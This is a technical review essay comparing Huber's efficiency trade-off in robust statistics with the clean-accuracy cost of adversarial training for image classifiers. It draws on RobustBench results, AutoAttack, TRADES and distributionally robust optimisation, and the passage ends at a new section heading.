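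The estimator has a more serious weakness under symmetric contamination. The mean and median then still converge to the same centre, so the estimator settles on the mean, whose worst-case variance is unlimited. Martin and Zamar used this weakness to justify considering only M-estimators. Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 has a somewhat higher maximum bias than the median, but its variance under 5% symmetric contamination never exceeds 1.257.

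### A breakdown point of one half

The breakdown point is the share of arbitrary data that an estimator tolerates before its value can go to infinity. It is 0 for the mean and 50% for the median, and 50% is the maximum for any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data.

Statisticians studied the conflict between breakdown and efficiency mainly in linear regression. Early high-breakdown methods performed badly on clean data. Least median of squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the median squared residual, has a breakdown point of 50%, but its error shrinks only as n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so its asymptotic efficiency is zero.

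Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, obtained the two properties in separate steps. The method starts with an inefficient fit that has a high breakdown point. The residuals from that fit give a robust estimate of the error scale, which an M-estimator uses to compute the final coefficients. These "MM-estimates" keep the 50% breakdown point and can have an efficiency close to 1. According to Gervini and Yohai, they never reach 1, and tuning them for higher efficiency increases their bias.

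Gervini and Yohai closed the remaining gap with a rule that deletes outliers only when there are too many of them. The rule starts with a robust fit, divides the residuals by a robust estimate of their scale, and compares the number of large residuals with the number expected under the Gaussian model. Suppose 40 of 1,000 observations are gross errors eight standard deviations out. Under the Gaussian model, practically all residuals would be smaller than that, but only 96% of the sample's are. The excess is 4%, so the rule deletes the 40 observations with the largest residuals and applies ordinary least squares to the rest.

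On clean data the excess is only random fluctuation, and the share of deleted observations falls to zero as the sample grows. The estimator then becomes equivalent to least squares, with efficiency 1. A fixed cut-off at 2.5 standard deviations would still delete about 12 of every 1,000 good observations at any sample size.

However, efficiency approaches its full level slowly as the sample grows. Gervini and Yohai simulated clean data for models with two and five coefficients, and used a robust fit called an S-estimate as the starting point for estimation. The table shows the efficiency relative to least squares.

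| Sample size | Two coefficients | Five coefficients |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The fixed cut-off reached 0.87 in both models at 1,000 observations, so the adaptive rule improves on it at that size, but the two rules perform almost equally in a sample of 50.

Another weakness is bias at contamination levels far below 50%. When the initial fit is the least median of squares, a concentrated group of bad observations can move Gervini and Yohai's estimate by as much as 0.54 error standard deviations at 5% contamination and 1.56 at 20%, with the explanatory variables in standard units. The maximum biases of the initial fit alone are nearly the same, 0.53 and 1.52, so the estimate gains efficiency with very little extra bias. But it can still be inaccurate when 20% of the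 data are bad, even though its breakdown point is 50%.

Fraiman and colleagues showed in simulations how misleading such an estimate can be, even in the simple location problem. They used Huber's estimator with k = 1.345, placed all the bad observations at four standard deviations, and calculated the usual 95% confidence intervals. With 10% bad data, the intervals contained the true centre in 91% of samples of size 20 but in only 39% of samples of size 200, because more data made the intervals narrower around the wrong value. With 20% bad data and 200 observations, they almost never contained the true centre.

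An estimator can have a high breakdown point without losing efficiency, because a high breakdown point only requires the error to stay finite when part of the sample is contaminated. Gervini and Yohai note that a fixed cut-off for deleting outliers could be so large that it would never delete anything from a realistic clean sample, and the estimator would still keep its breakdown point. Gross errors just inside the cut-off could then shift the estimate by an enormous, though finite, amount.

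### Closeness in Hellinger distance

The estimator in Beran (1977), in *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models*, combines full efficiency with robustness in a different way. It first smooths the data into an estimated density g, and then chooses the model density f that is closest to g in Hellinger distance. The squared distance is

$$\int\big(\sqrt{f}-\sqrt{g}\big)^2\,dx = 2 - 2\int\sqrt{fg}\,dx,$$

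so the closest model density is the one with the largest overlap ∫√(fg).

Suppose 95% of the data are Gaussian around 0 and the other 5% form a clump around 10, both with standard deviation 1. In a very large sample, the clump moves the mean by 0.5 and the median by 0.066. It moves the minimum Hellinger distance estimate by less than 0.0001, because a Gaussian near 0 barely overlaps the clump, and moving it slightly to the right adds almost no overlap.

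Since Beran's estimator is fully efficient, its influence function must be the mean's, which is unbounded. The apparent contradiction with its robustness comes from the order of the limits, because the influence function keeps the bad data at a fixed point while their share shrinks to zero. For Beran's estimator, it is accurate only while the bad data are sparse compared with the Gaussian density at that point. At ten standard deviations this density is about 10⁻²², so a single stray observation in any real sample far exceeds that limit. Lindsay (1994), in *Efficiency Versus Robustness*, argues that the influence function is therefore a poor measure of robustness for this family of methods, and constructs members of the family with full efficiency and a 50% breakdown point. The family still has a trade-off, but it is in second-order terms, which shrink faster than the main 1/n part of the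 variance.

Beran also proved that the estimator has minimax robustness, but only within a small Hellinger neighbourhood of the model. The radius of such a neighbourhood shrinks like 1/√n (Beran, 1981, *Efficient Robust Estimates in Parametric Models*), and a Hellinger distance of 1/√n allows distant outliers to make up only about 1/n of the sample. That is about one bad observation, whatever the sample size. A Huber-type contamination share of 1/√n would allow 100 bad observations in a sample of 10,000.

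A single distant outlier can ruin the mean, but the problem is mild enough that an estimator can guard against it without losing efficiency. Kohl reports that for some standard versions of the problem with Hellinger neighbourhoods, the optimal robust influence function is the classical, fully efficient one. With Huber-type neighbourhoods, the optimal function is clipped and loses some efficiency.

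The Hellinger approach also has trouble with rounding. A continuous distribution and its rounded version have no overlap, so the Hellinger distance between them is the largest possible, even if rounding moves no value by more than 0.001. Beran replied that one can model the data as discrete from the start.

### Adaptive estimators and Huber's own model

The most direct challenge to Huber's trade-off comes from within his symmetric model. In *Adaptive Maximum Likelihood Estimators of a Location Parameter*, Stone (1975) proved that a single estimator can attain the best possible asymptotic variance, 1/I(F), at every symmetric distribution F. Such adaptive estimators use the sample to estimate the shape of the density f, then apply approximately the best ψ for that shape, −f′/f.

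In Huber's game the statistician has to choose one ψ in advance. An adaptive estimator instead fits ψ to the shape of F, which can be estimated from a large sample. Its asymptotic variance on clean Gaussian data is 1, so it loses no efficiency there. Its worst-case variance at 5% contamination is 1/I(F₀) = 1.256, the same as for clipping at 1.398, which does lose efficiency on clean data. For large samples, the adaptive estimator is therefore at least as good as clipping on every smooth symmetric distribution and better on clean data.

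Huber's theorem still holds, but the efficiency loss it describes comes from fixing ψ before seeing the data. Protection against symmetric contamination is possible without that loss.

This way of avoiding the trade-off is less attractive in practice because it requires estimating the density, which clipping does not. A sample of 100 with 5% contamination contains about five bad observations, which give very little information about the shape of the tails. Stone's result holds for each fixed distribution as n grows, but it gives no sample size that suffices for all of them.

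The method also relies on symmetry to define the centre. If bad observations all fall on one side, an estimator that learns only the combined shape cannot separate the contamination from the rest. Beran (1978), in *An Efficient and Robust Adaptive Estimator of Location*, reduces this problem with an adaptive version of the Hellinger method. It is fully efficient at every symmetric density with finite Fisher information and resists small asymmetric disturbances. Under larger one-sided contamination, the lower bound on bias from Huber's two mirror-image distributions still applies to adaptive estimators. Hampel considered adaptive estimators "more nonparametric than robust in spirit", though he acknowledged that mild adaptation had already proved useful in simulations.

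### Which losses are unavoidable

Huber's efficiency loss is thus specific to one kind of protection and one class of estimators. To explain the accuracy loss in classifiers this way, one has to show that adversarial training imposes a comparable restriction, not just that both methods protect against something. In the table, a loss is "forced" if no estimator of the stated kind can avoid it on clean Gaussian data, even in very large samples.

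| Kind of robustness | Forced loss of efficiency | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded influence | Always some, but as small as one likes | The premium reaches 57% at the lowest possible cap |
| Smallest worst-case variance under symmetric contamination, with ψ fixed in advance | 4.7% premium at ε = 0.05 | Depends on ε |
| The same worst-case variance, with an adaptive estimator | None | Needs symmetry and large samples |
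| Smallest maximum bias, among M-estimators | 57% premium, for the median | About 5% if the maximum bias may be a third larger |
| Maximum bias slightly above the median's, with any estimator | None | The variance may be unlimited under symmetric contamination |
| 50% breakdown point | None | The bias can be large well below 50% contamination |
| Minimax robustness in a shrinking Hellinger neighbourhood | None | Allows only a few gross errors, however large the sample |

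## Measuring the accuracy cost of adversarial training

The efficiency loss in Huber's trade-off can be calculated from a formula. Researchers have no such formula for the accuracy lost to adversarial training on real photographs, so they have to train two models and compare them, and the result depends heavily on which two they choose.

### The procedure

1. Choose a dataset, a norm and a perturbation radius r.
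2. Train one model ordinarily and one adversarially, with the same architecture, training images and data augmentation.
3. Attack the second model with a strong set of attacks, to confirm that it is robust at radius r.
4. Subtract its standard accuracy from that of the ordinary model.

A measured drop in accuracy of a few tenths of a percentage point can be due to sampling error. With 10,000 test images and two accuracies near 95%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points if the two models' errors are independent, and smaller if the models tend to misclassify the same images.

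The third step is necessary because a defence that doesn't work may reduce standard accuracy very little. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Four of the 98 defended models on its list for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. One of these four has a standard accuracy of 93.79%, slightly higher than that of the most robust model on the list.

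The leaderboard's standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust the step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and needs only the model's outputs, so it still works when a defence makes gradients uninformative. Testers don't have to tune any of the four for each model, which removes a common cause of weak attacks.

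Each attack in AutoAttack tries only the pictures that the model still labels correctly after the earlier attacks, and a picture counts as robustly classified only if every attack fails on it. Croce and colleagues give an example with 50 pictures, and the model labels 46 of them correctly. A simple projected gradient descent attack leaves a robust accuracy of 58%. The first AutoAttack component fools the model on 19 of the 46 pictures, and the second on one of the remaining 27. That leaves 26 of the 50 pictures, or 52%, before the other two attacks have run.

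AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. It measured a robust accuracy of 71.28% for one network on the CIFAR-10 list, but perturbations made for a related network lowered that to 64.20%. *RobustBench* therefore also accepts results from attacks that outside researchers design for a particular model.

### How the choice of models changes the answer

WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers that are ten times as wide as in the basic design, is a common test case. Bunzel takes the ordinarily trained network's accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images to be 96.0%, while RobustBench lists it as 94.78%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a version trained to be robust within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 that scores 95.16% on the same images. This is 0.8 points below the first baseline and 0.4 points above the second.

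The training data differ too. The 2023 recipe adds millions of synthetic pictures from an image generator, which the usual ordinary baselines don't use. Extra data can matter more than the choice of baseline. A robust WideResNet-70-16 from 2020 scored 85.29% after training on CIFAR-10 alone and 91.10% with additional pictures. The additional pictures reduce the model's accuracy gap relative to any fixed baseline by 5.8 points, although an ordinary model might also have improved with them.

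Even with the same architecture, dataset and radius, the amount of accuracy lost to adversarial training depends heavily on the details of training. Croce and colleagues list three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet at radius 4/255, along with an ordinary ResNet-50 that has 76.52% standard accuracy. The robust networks' standard accuracy is 12.5, 14.0 and 20.9 points lower. The network that lost the least standard accuracy also has the highest robust accuracy, 34.96%. The one that lost the most was trained with a method designed to make adversarial training fast, and it has the lowest robust accuracy, 26.24%.

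Architecture has a similar effect. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that minor changes to the network and the training scheme greatly affect robustness. One change replaces the first layer of a vision transformer, which normally cuts the picture into patches, with a few convolutional layers. The paper's robust ViT-B scores 76.30% on unaltered pictures and 54.66% under attack. An earlier robust ViT-B, with the usual first layer and a different training scheme, scores 68.38% and 34.40%.

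### The first measurements

Mądry and colleagues made one of the first comparisons in 2017. Their wide residual network reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a drop of 7.9 points. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. RobustBench later measured 44.04% with AutoAttack, close to the original figure.

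On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 99.2% to 98.8%, even though the radius was 0.3 of the full brightness range. But some small networks that classified accurately after ordinary training gave every picture the same label after adversarial training, losing nearly all of their accuracy.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the balance between the two goals adjustable. Their method, TRADES, minimises

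$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r}L\big(f(x_i),f(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big],$$

where f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ.) The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second penalises the network if a permitted perturbation changes its output, whether or not the original output was right. A larger β gives more weight to stability and less to accuracy.

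They trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β, and ran a similar series on MNIST with a smaller network and a radius of 0.1. The table shows four of the ten values.

| β | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST standard | MNIST robust |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
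| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 increases robust accuracy by 11.2 points and lowers standard accuracy by 1.8. Raising it from 4 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowers standard accuracy by 1.2. The accuracy cost at a given radius therefore varies with the robust accuracy achieved, and reporting one without the other means little. On MNIST, standard accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point across the whole series of β values.

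Zhang and colleagues compared methods on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, which reached 95.29% with ordinary training. In their run, Mądry and colleagues' method scored 85.49%, which is 9.8 points lower, so repeating the experiment in a different setting changed the drop by about two points. TRADES scored 6.7 points lower than ordinary training with β = 1 and 10.4 points lower with β = 6. With β = 1, it beat Mądry and colleagues' published model both on unaltered pictures (88.64% compared with 87.30%) and under the same kind of attack (49.14% compared with 47.04%). The published model therefore lost more accuracy than its robustness required.

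### VanillaBench

Single comparisons like these vary too much to show how much adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. Bunzel's July 2026 study compares the accuracy of each of the 186 models in four RobustBench categories with several baselines from ordinary models. Some baselines come from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results: the best accuracy, the median, and the best accuracy up to the year the robust model appeared. Others come from ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

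The table gives the robust models' average shortfall in percentage points. If an average covers only part of a category, the number of models it covers is in brackets.

| Category | Models | Exact architecture | Exact or similar architecture | Median ordinary model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.9 (41) | 7.6 (96) | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 4.0 (9) | 3.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
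| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 14.0 (10) | 17.5 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 17.9 |

The last column is useful to someone choosing between a robust classifier and the best ordinary one. But the column overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures and often far more training data. On ImageNet, the best ordinary result is CoCa's 91.0%, and CoCa was pretrained on a very large collection of captioned images. Bunzel tried to exclude models with extra data, but the filter relies on labels from Papers with Code and did not remove CoCa.

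The exact matches are the right comparison for explaining why adversarial training lowers accuracy, and the average drop among them is between 4 and 14 points. Individual drops vary widely around these averages, from 2.2 to 15.8 points among the exact matches for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm.

Robust models have become more accurate over time. Their average standard accuracy on ImageNet was 62.6% for models published in 2019 and 77.4% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, it fell from 87.1% in 2018 to 84.6% in 2020, rose to 93.2% in 2023, and fell to 91.4% in 2024. These averages cover whichever models researchers submitted, so they don't separate the effect of better training methods from the effects of larger networks and additional data.

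The study has several weaknesses. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from papers and model collections instead of training the models, so the robust and ordinary models being compared may differ in augmentation, training length and other details. For ImageNet, the study uses an older set of ordinary models, although a newer set with an improved training recipe exists. This probably makes the cost look smaller. The study also counts all 30 ImageNet models as exact matches, although several have a modified first layer. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra training data, and the list contains no model from after 2024.

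For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version and used a related architecture as the baseline instead. For example, the baseline for WideResNet-70-16 is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10. This substitution seems to have caused an error on CIFAR-100. Bunzel lists one robust WideResNet-70-16 with a standard accuracy of 75.13% on that dataset, 20.21 points below its baseline. The baseline must then be 95.34%, the smaller network's accuracy on the much easier CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 17.5-point average is therefore too high, and the 14.0 points from the ten exact matches are a better estimate.

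### Robust models that match their baseline

A robust model as accurate as its ordinary counterpart would show that the accuracy cost is avoidable, at least for that architecture and radius. Bunzel reports two robust models that are more accurate than their matched baselines, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 norm and the other by 0.39 points on ImageNet.

Bunzel's ImageNet average mistakenly includes an ordinary network. Croce and colleagues' ImageNet list contains 29 robust models and the ordinary ResNet-50, which has 76.52% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Bunzel's average standard accuracy for the category, 73.12%, can be reproduced only by including the ResNet-50. Without it, the average ImageNet cost rises from 8.5 to about 8.8 points.

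The CIFAR-10 model really is robust, with a standard accuracy of 95.74% and a robust accuracy of 82.32%. Two others in the category also exceed their baseline, by 0.20 and 0.17 points. All three are WideResNet-70-16 networks, but their baseline is a smaller network, WideResNet-40-8, with an accuracy of 95.34%. None of the three reaches the 96.0% that Bunzel reports for WideResNet-28-10. The margins are also about as large as the sampling error. These models show that the cost at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can be very small, but not that it is zero.

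Among the exact matches for the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, the model that loses the least clean accuracy, 2.2 points, is one of the four defences that AutoAttack defeats almost completely. Its robust accuracy is 1.35%. But a WideResNet-28-10 with a robust accuracy of 63.89% loses only 2.3 points, so a robust model can also have a small loss.

Some of the most accurate entries combine a robust network with an ordinary one. The next table compares the most robust single network in each ℓ∞ category with MixedNUTS, a 2024 method of this kind. Each cell lists standard accuracy, then robust accuracy.

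| Dataset | Most robust single network | MixedNUTS |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.68% / 73.71% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.62% / 59.68% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

The combination works best on CIFAR-100, where it gains 7.9 points of standard accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy, according to RobustBench. A different mixture comes within 0.11 points of its baseline on CIFAR-10, but that baseline is again WideResNet-40-8, and the ordinary ResNet-152 inside the mixture would be a fairer one. These systems therefore don't show that adversarial training can be done without reducing accuracy, but they do show that a classifier can be considerably more accurate than the best adversarially trained network and almost as robust.

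### Models from 2025 and 2026

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard changed little after Bunzel's cut-off. In April 2026 its top entry was still a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images.

Recent work without additional training images finds accuracy costs close to the early ones. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) retrained several methods in the same code and averaged three runs of each. With Mądry and colleagues' method, a WideResNet-28-10 reached a standard accuracy of 87.49% on CIFAR-10 and 59.95% on CIFAR-100, which is 8.5 and 20.8 points below Bunzel's ordinary baselines. The paper's new method reached 87.54% and 59.89%, with gains in robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 0.8 and 0.5 points. Nearly a decade of changes to the training objective has evidently done little to reduce the accuracy cost for this network when it is trained without additional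 images.

One of their experiments does suggest that adversarial training loses more accuracy than robustness requires. They picked out training images that the model classifies correctly but that a perturbation of less than 0.8/255 can push into another class. Training on these images with perturbations of that size, instead of the full 8/255, improved standard accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged.

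Researchers have also made large pretrained models robust, but it is harder to tell from the published figures how much accuracy these models lost. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the standard accuracy of four high-performing robust ImageNet models, including the large networks ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, and their accuracy under two attacks, on a sample of 1,000 pictures. It does not include ordinary versions of these models for comparison. On Croce and colleagues' list, robust versions of ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L have a standard accuracy of about 78 to 79%. At an accuracy near 78%, a sample of 1,000 pictures has a standard error of 1.3 points, so it could not detect a small loss even with that comparison.

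A further problem is choosing a baseline for CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and can classify pictures from datasets it was never specifically trained on. Researchers make it robust by adversarial fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on perturbed pictures. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) compares two ways of doing this for a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image network. The usual way trains the model on the labels of one dataset. The alternative keeps training it to match pictures from the web with their captions, and gives higher robust and standard accuracy. One version has an average standard accuracy of 55.84% over the test datasets. To find how much accuracy is lost to robustness, one would have to compare that figure with the accuracy of a CLIP model that had the same fine-tuning without perturbations. The original CLIP is a less suitable baseline,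 because fine-tuning on new data can itself change the accuracy on other datasets.

### Radius and number of classes

At radius zero, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. Mądry and colleagues point out that at an ℓ∞ radius of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The loss of accuracy must therefore become large somewhere in between. The leaderboards don't show exactly how it grows with the radius, because each category uses only one radius and the two CIFAR-10 categories also use different norms.

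The 2023 recipe with synthetic images allows a rough comparison because it used the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, in three categories. The ordinary accuracies in the table are Bunzel's baselines.

| Category | Ordinary | Robust | Cost in points | Increase in error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 96.0% | 95.16% | 0.8 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.0% | 92.44% | 3.6 | 89% |
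| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 80.75% | 72.58% | 8.2 | 42% |

On CIFAR-10, defending against the stronger ℓ∞ attacker costs about four times as much accuracy as defending against the ℓ2 attacker.

Going from 10 classes to 100 more than doubles the accuracy loss in percentage points. But the ordinary network already makes nearly five times as many errors on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, so the proportional increase in errors is smaller there. The same is true of Wang and colleagues' results without synthetic images, where adversarial training triples the error rate on CIFAR-10 and doubles it on CIFAR-100.

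This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, so CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class and CIFAR-100 has only 500. Some of the larger accuracy drop on CIFAR-100 may come from having fewer examples of each class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a smaller average drop than CIFAR-100, but it also has over a million training images, and the attacks on its robust models use only half the ℓ∞ radius.

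## Matching the parts of the two trade-offs

On average, adversarially trained networks are 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture. Whether Huber's trade-off could explain this loss depends first on how closely the two problems match.

| | Huber's estimator | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| What the opponent changes | The sample used for estimation | The input that the finished model has to classify |
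| How many points | A share ε | All of them |
| How far | Any distance | At most r |
| When the opponent acts | Before the estimate exists | After training has ended |
| What the method protects | The estimate of a fixed quantity | Predictions on altered inputs |
| What the method limits | The effect of one observation on the estimate | The effect of a small input change on the prediction |
| Loss on clean data | The estimate varies more from sample to sample | More errors on unaltered inputs |

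The two problems differ in every row, so the rest of the comparison is about how these differences affect the loss on clean data.

### Past contamination and future attacks

A review by Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, is mainly about the difference in timing. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses parameters that keep the expected loss low under every data distribution close to the observed one. Adversarial training is one such method, where the nearby distributions are those an opponent can produce by moving each data point by at most a distance r. Blanchet and colleagues describe distributionally robust optimisation and robust statistics as "fundamentally different philosophies" that lead to completely different types of estimators.

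In robust statistics the damage has already happened when the statistician starts work. The data contain errors, but the estimate will be used in a clean world, so the sensible thing to do is to undo the errors. The statistician considers all the clean datasets that could plausibly lie behind the observed one and picks the dataset and the parameters that fit each other best. This is a minimum inside a minimum:

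$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{Q\ \text{near the data}}\ E_Q[\text{loss}(\theta)].$$

In distributionally robust optimisation the data are clean and the damage comes later, when the parameters are already fixed. Nobody can undo a change that has not happened yet, so the method prepares for the worst one:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\ \text{near the data}}\ E_Q[\text{loss}(\theta)].$$

This is consistent with Huber's own description of his problem, in which the statistician chooses ψ first and the opponent then chooses the distribution. The statistician commits to a rule in advance but applies it to data that the opponent has already contaminated, so the estimate can still respond to the contamination. Clipping, for example, discounts whichever observations turn out to lie far from the rest. A trained network, by contrast, does not refit itself when it receives an altered picture.

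Blanchet and colleagues illustrate the optimistic approach with a result by Jiang and Xie that leads to the median. The statistician chooses a weight ωᵢ for each observation, together with the estimate T, to minimise Σωᵢ(xᵢ − T)². The weights must satisfy Σ1/ωᵢ = n², so the statistician cannot set them all to zero. For any given T, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distances |xᵢ − T|, and the sum then equals the square of the average distance. The best T is therefore the point with the smallest average distance to the data, which is the median.

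Huber's loss function has an optimistic form too. For a residual t and a clipping limit k, it equals

$$\rho(t)=\min_{s}\left\{\tfrac12(t-s)^2+k|s|\right\}.$$

Here s is a correction that the statistician may apply to the observation, with a penalty of k per unit of distance. If the residual is smaller than k, the best correction is zero. If it is larger, the best correction reduces it to exactly k. With k = 1.398, a residual of 5 gets a correction of 3.602.

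In adversarial training with squared loss, the corresponding expression is

$$\max_{|\delta|\le r}\tfrac12(t+\delta)^2=\tfrac12\big(|t|+r\big)^2.$$

In adversarial training, the imagined change makes the fit worse, so with r = 1, a residual of 5 counts as 6. This pushes every observation away from the estimate, whereas Huber's method pulls distant observations towards it.

The same division appears in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024). They note that the optimistic counterpart of distributionally robust optimisation recovers many estimators from robust statistics, and relate the pessimistic version to adversarial training.

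### A few distant points or small shifts everywhere

Another obstacle, besides timing, is that Huber's opponent can move a few observations any distance, while the classifier's opponent moves every input a little. A second paper by much the same group, *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows how much this difference matters even when the statistician only wants to clean a dataset.

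The method in that paper moves data points to make them fit better, subject to a budget for the total cost of the moves. If the cost is the square of the distance, moving one point by 10 units costs 100 and moving ten points by one unit each costs only 10, so the method spreads the movement over many points. If the cost is the square root of the distance, the single long move costs 3.2 and the ten short ones still cost 10, so the method moves a few points a long way. In a simulated regression with outliers, the square-root cost corrected only the outliers and gave the right line. The squared cost, which suits small shifts across all the data, moved good and bad points towards each other and gave a wrong line whatever the budget.

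Classical robust statistics does have a measure for small shifts. Hampel's local-shift sensitivity is the largest effect, per unit of distance, of moving an observation from x to a nearby point y. Loh defines it through the influence function:

$$\lambda^*=\sup_{x\ne y}\frac{|\mathrm{IF}(y)-\mathrm{IF}(x)|}{|y-x|}.$$

Local-shift sensitivity is the steepest slope of the influence function. For the mean, IF(x) = x, so the slope is 1 everywhere. For Huber's estimator with k = 1.40, the slope is 1/E[ψ′] = 1/0.838, or about 1.19, between the clipping limits and zero beyond them. The median's influence function jumps from −1.253 to +1.253 at the centre, so its local-shift sensitivity is infinite. An observation that crosses the centre changes the median noticeably, however little it moves.

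This measure reverses the usual ranking. The mean, which has no protection against outliers, is the least sensitive of the three to small shifts, and the median is the most sensitive. Clipping makes an estimator slightly more sensitive because it gives the observations in the middle more weight to make up for those it clips.

Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, studied an opponent who sees the whole sample and may change every observation, within a budget. They measured an estimator's sensitivity as how far the estimate moves per unit of budget, for very small budgets. No location M-estimator has a sensitivity below 1, and the mean attains 1 for every sample and every form of budget they considered. They then sought the estimator with the lowest sensitivity among those that also cap the influence of a single outlier. Its ψ again flattens in the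 tails, so there is a trade-off between resistance to outliers and resistance to small shifts. Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, found the same trade-off when estimating location and scale together.

The size of the conflict depends on the form of the budget. The next table gives the sensitivities for large Gaussian samples. The first two rows follow from Lai and Bayraktar's formulas.

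| What the budget limits | Mean | Clipping at 1.398 | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The average distance moved | 1 | 1.19 | unlimited |
| The root-mean-square distance moved | 1 | 1.09 | unlimited |
| The distance moved by each observation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, no observation can move up by more than r, so the estimate rises most when all of them move up by exactly r. That shift raises each of these estimators by r. The median does badly under the other two budgets because the opponent can use the whole budget on the few observations in the middle.

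Adversarial training gives every picture its own limit r, so the last row is the closest match. In that row, the mean, the clipped estimate and the median are equally sensitive. A statistician worried only about this kind of change would have no reason to give up any of the mean's efficiency.

Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, proved a stronger result for a root-mean-square limit on the movement. When every observation may shift, the sample mean has the smallest worst-case squared error of any estimator, for every size of shift. The result holds in any number of dimensions, whether the opponent moves all observations by the same amount, alters each one independently, or coordinates the changes after seeing the sample. Chao and Dobriban call this an "intriguing contrast" with Huber's model, where the mean is usually not optimal.

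For a single quantity, a standard deviation σ and a limit r, the worst-case squared errors are

$$r^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\quad\text{(the same shift for all)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(r+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\right)^2\quad\text{(coordinated shifts)}.$$

With σ = 1, r = 0.1 and 100 observations, these are 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.01 for clean data. With 10,000 observations they are 0.0101 and 0.0121. More data reduces the sampling error, but no estimator can get below r² = 0.01, because a shifted sample looks the same as a sample with a different centre. The mean provides this protection without losing any efficiency on clean data.

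This does not hold for every distribution. Chao and Dobriban also considered observations spread uniformly over an interval of length 1 with an unknown centre. The best estimate from clean data is the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations, with a squared error of 1/[2(n + 1)(n + 2)]. For 100 observations this is about 0.00005, while the mean's squared error is about 0.0008, 17 times as large. But the midpoint depends on just two observations, so small coordinated shifts can disturb it badly, and once the shifts are larger than about 1/n, the mean is better. Robustness to small shifts does reduce efficiency here, because it means giving up the unusually informative edges of the distribution, which a Gaussian distribution doesn't have.

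These results show that Huber's efficiency loss comes from resisting gross errors, and that resisting small shifts of Gaussian data causes no such loss. However, they all concern changes to the training sample and do not cover a model that has to withstand changes to its inputs after training.

### Two ways to lose accuracy

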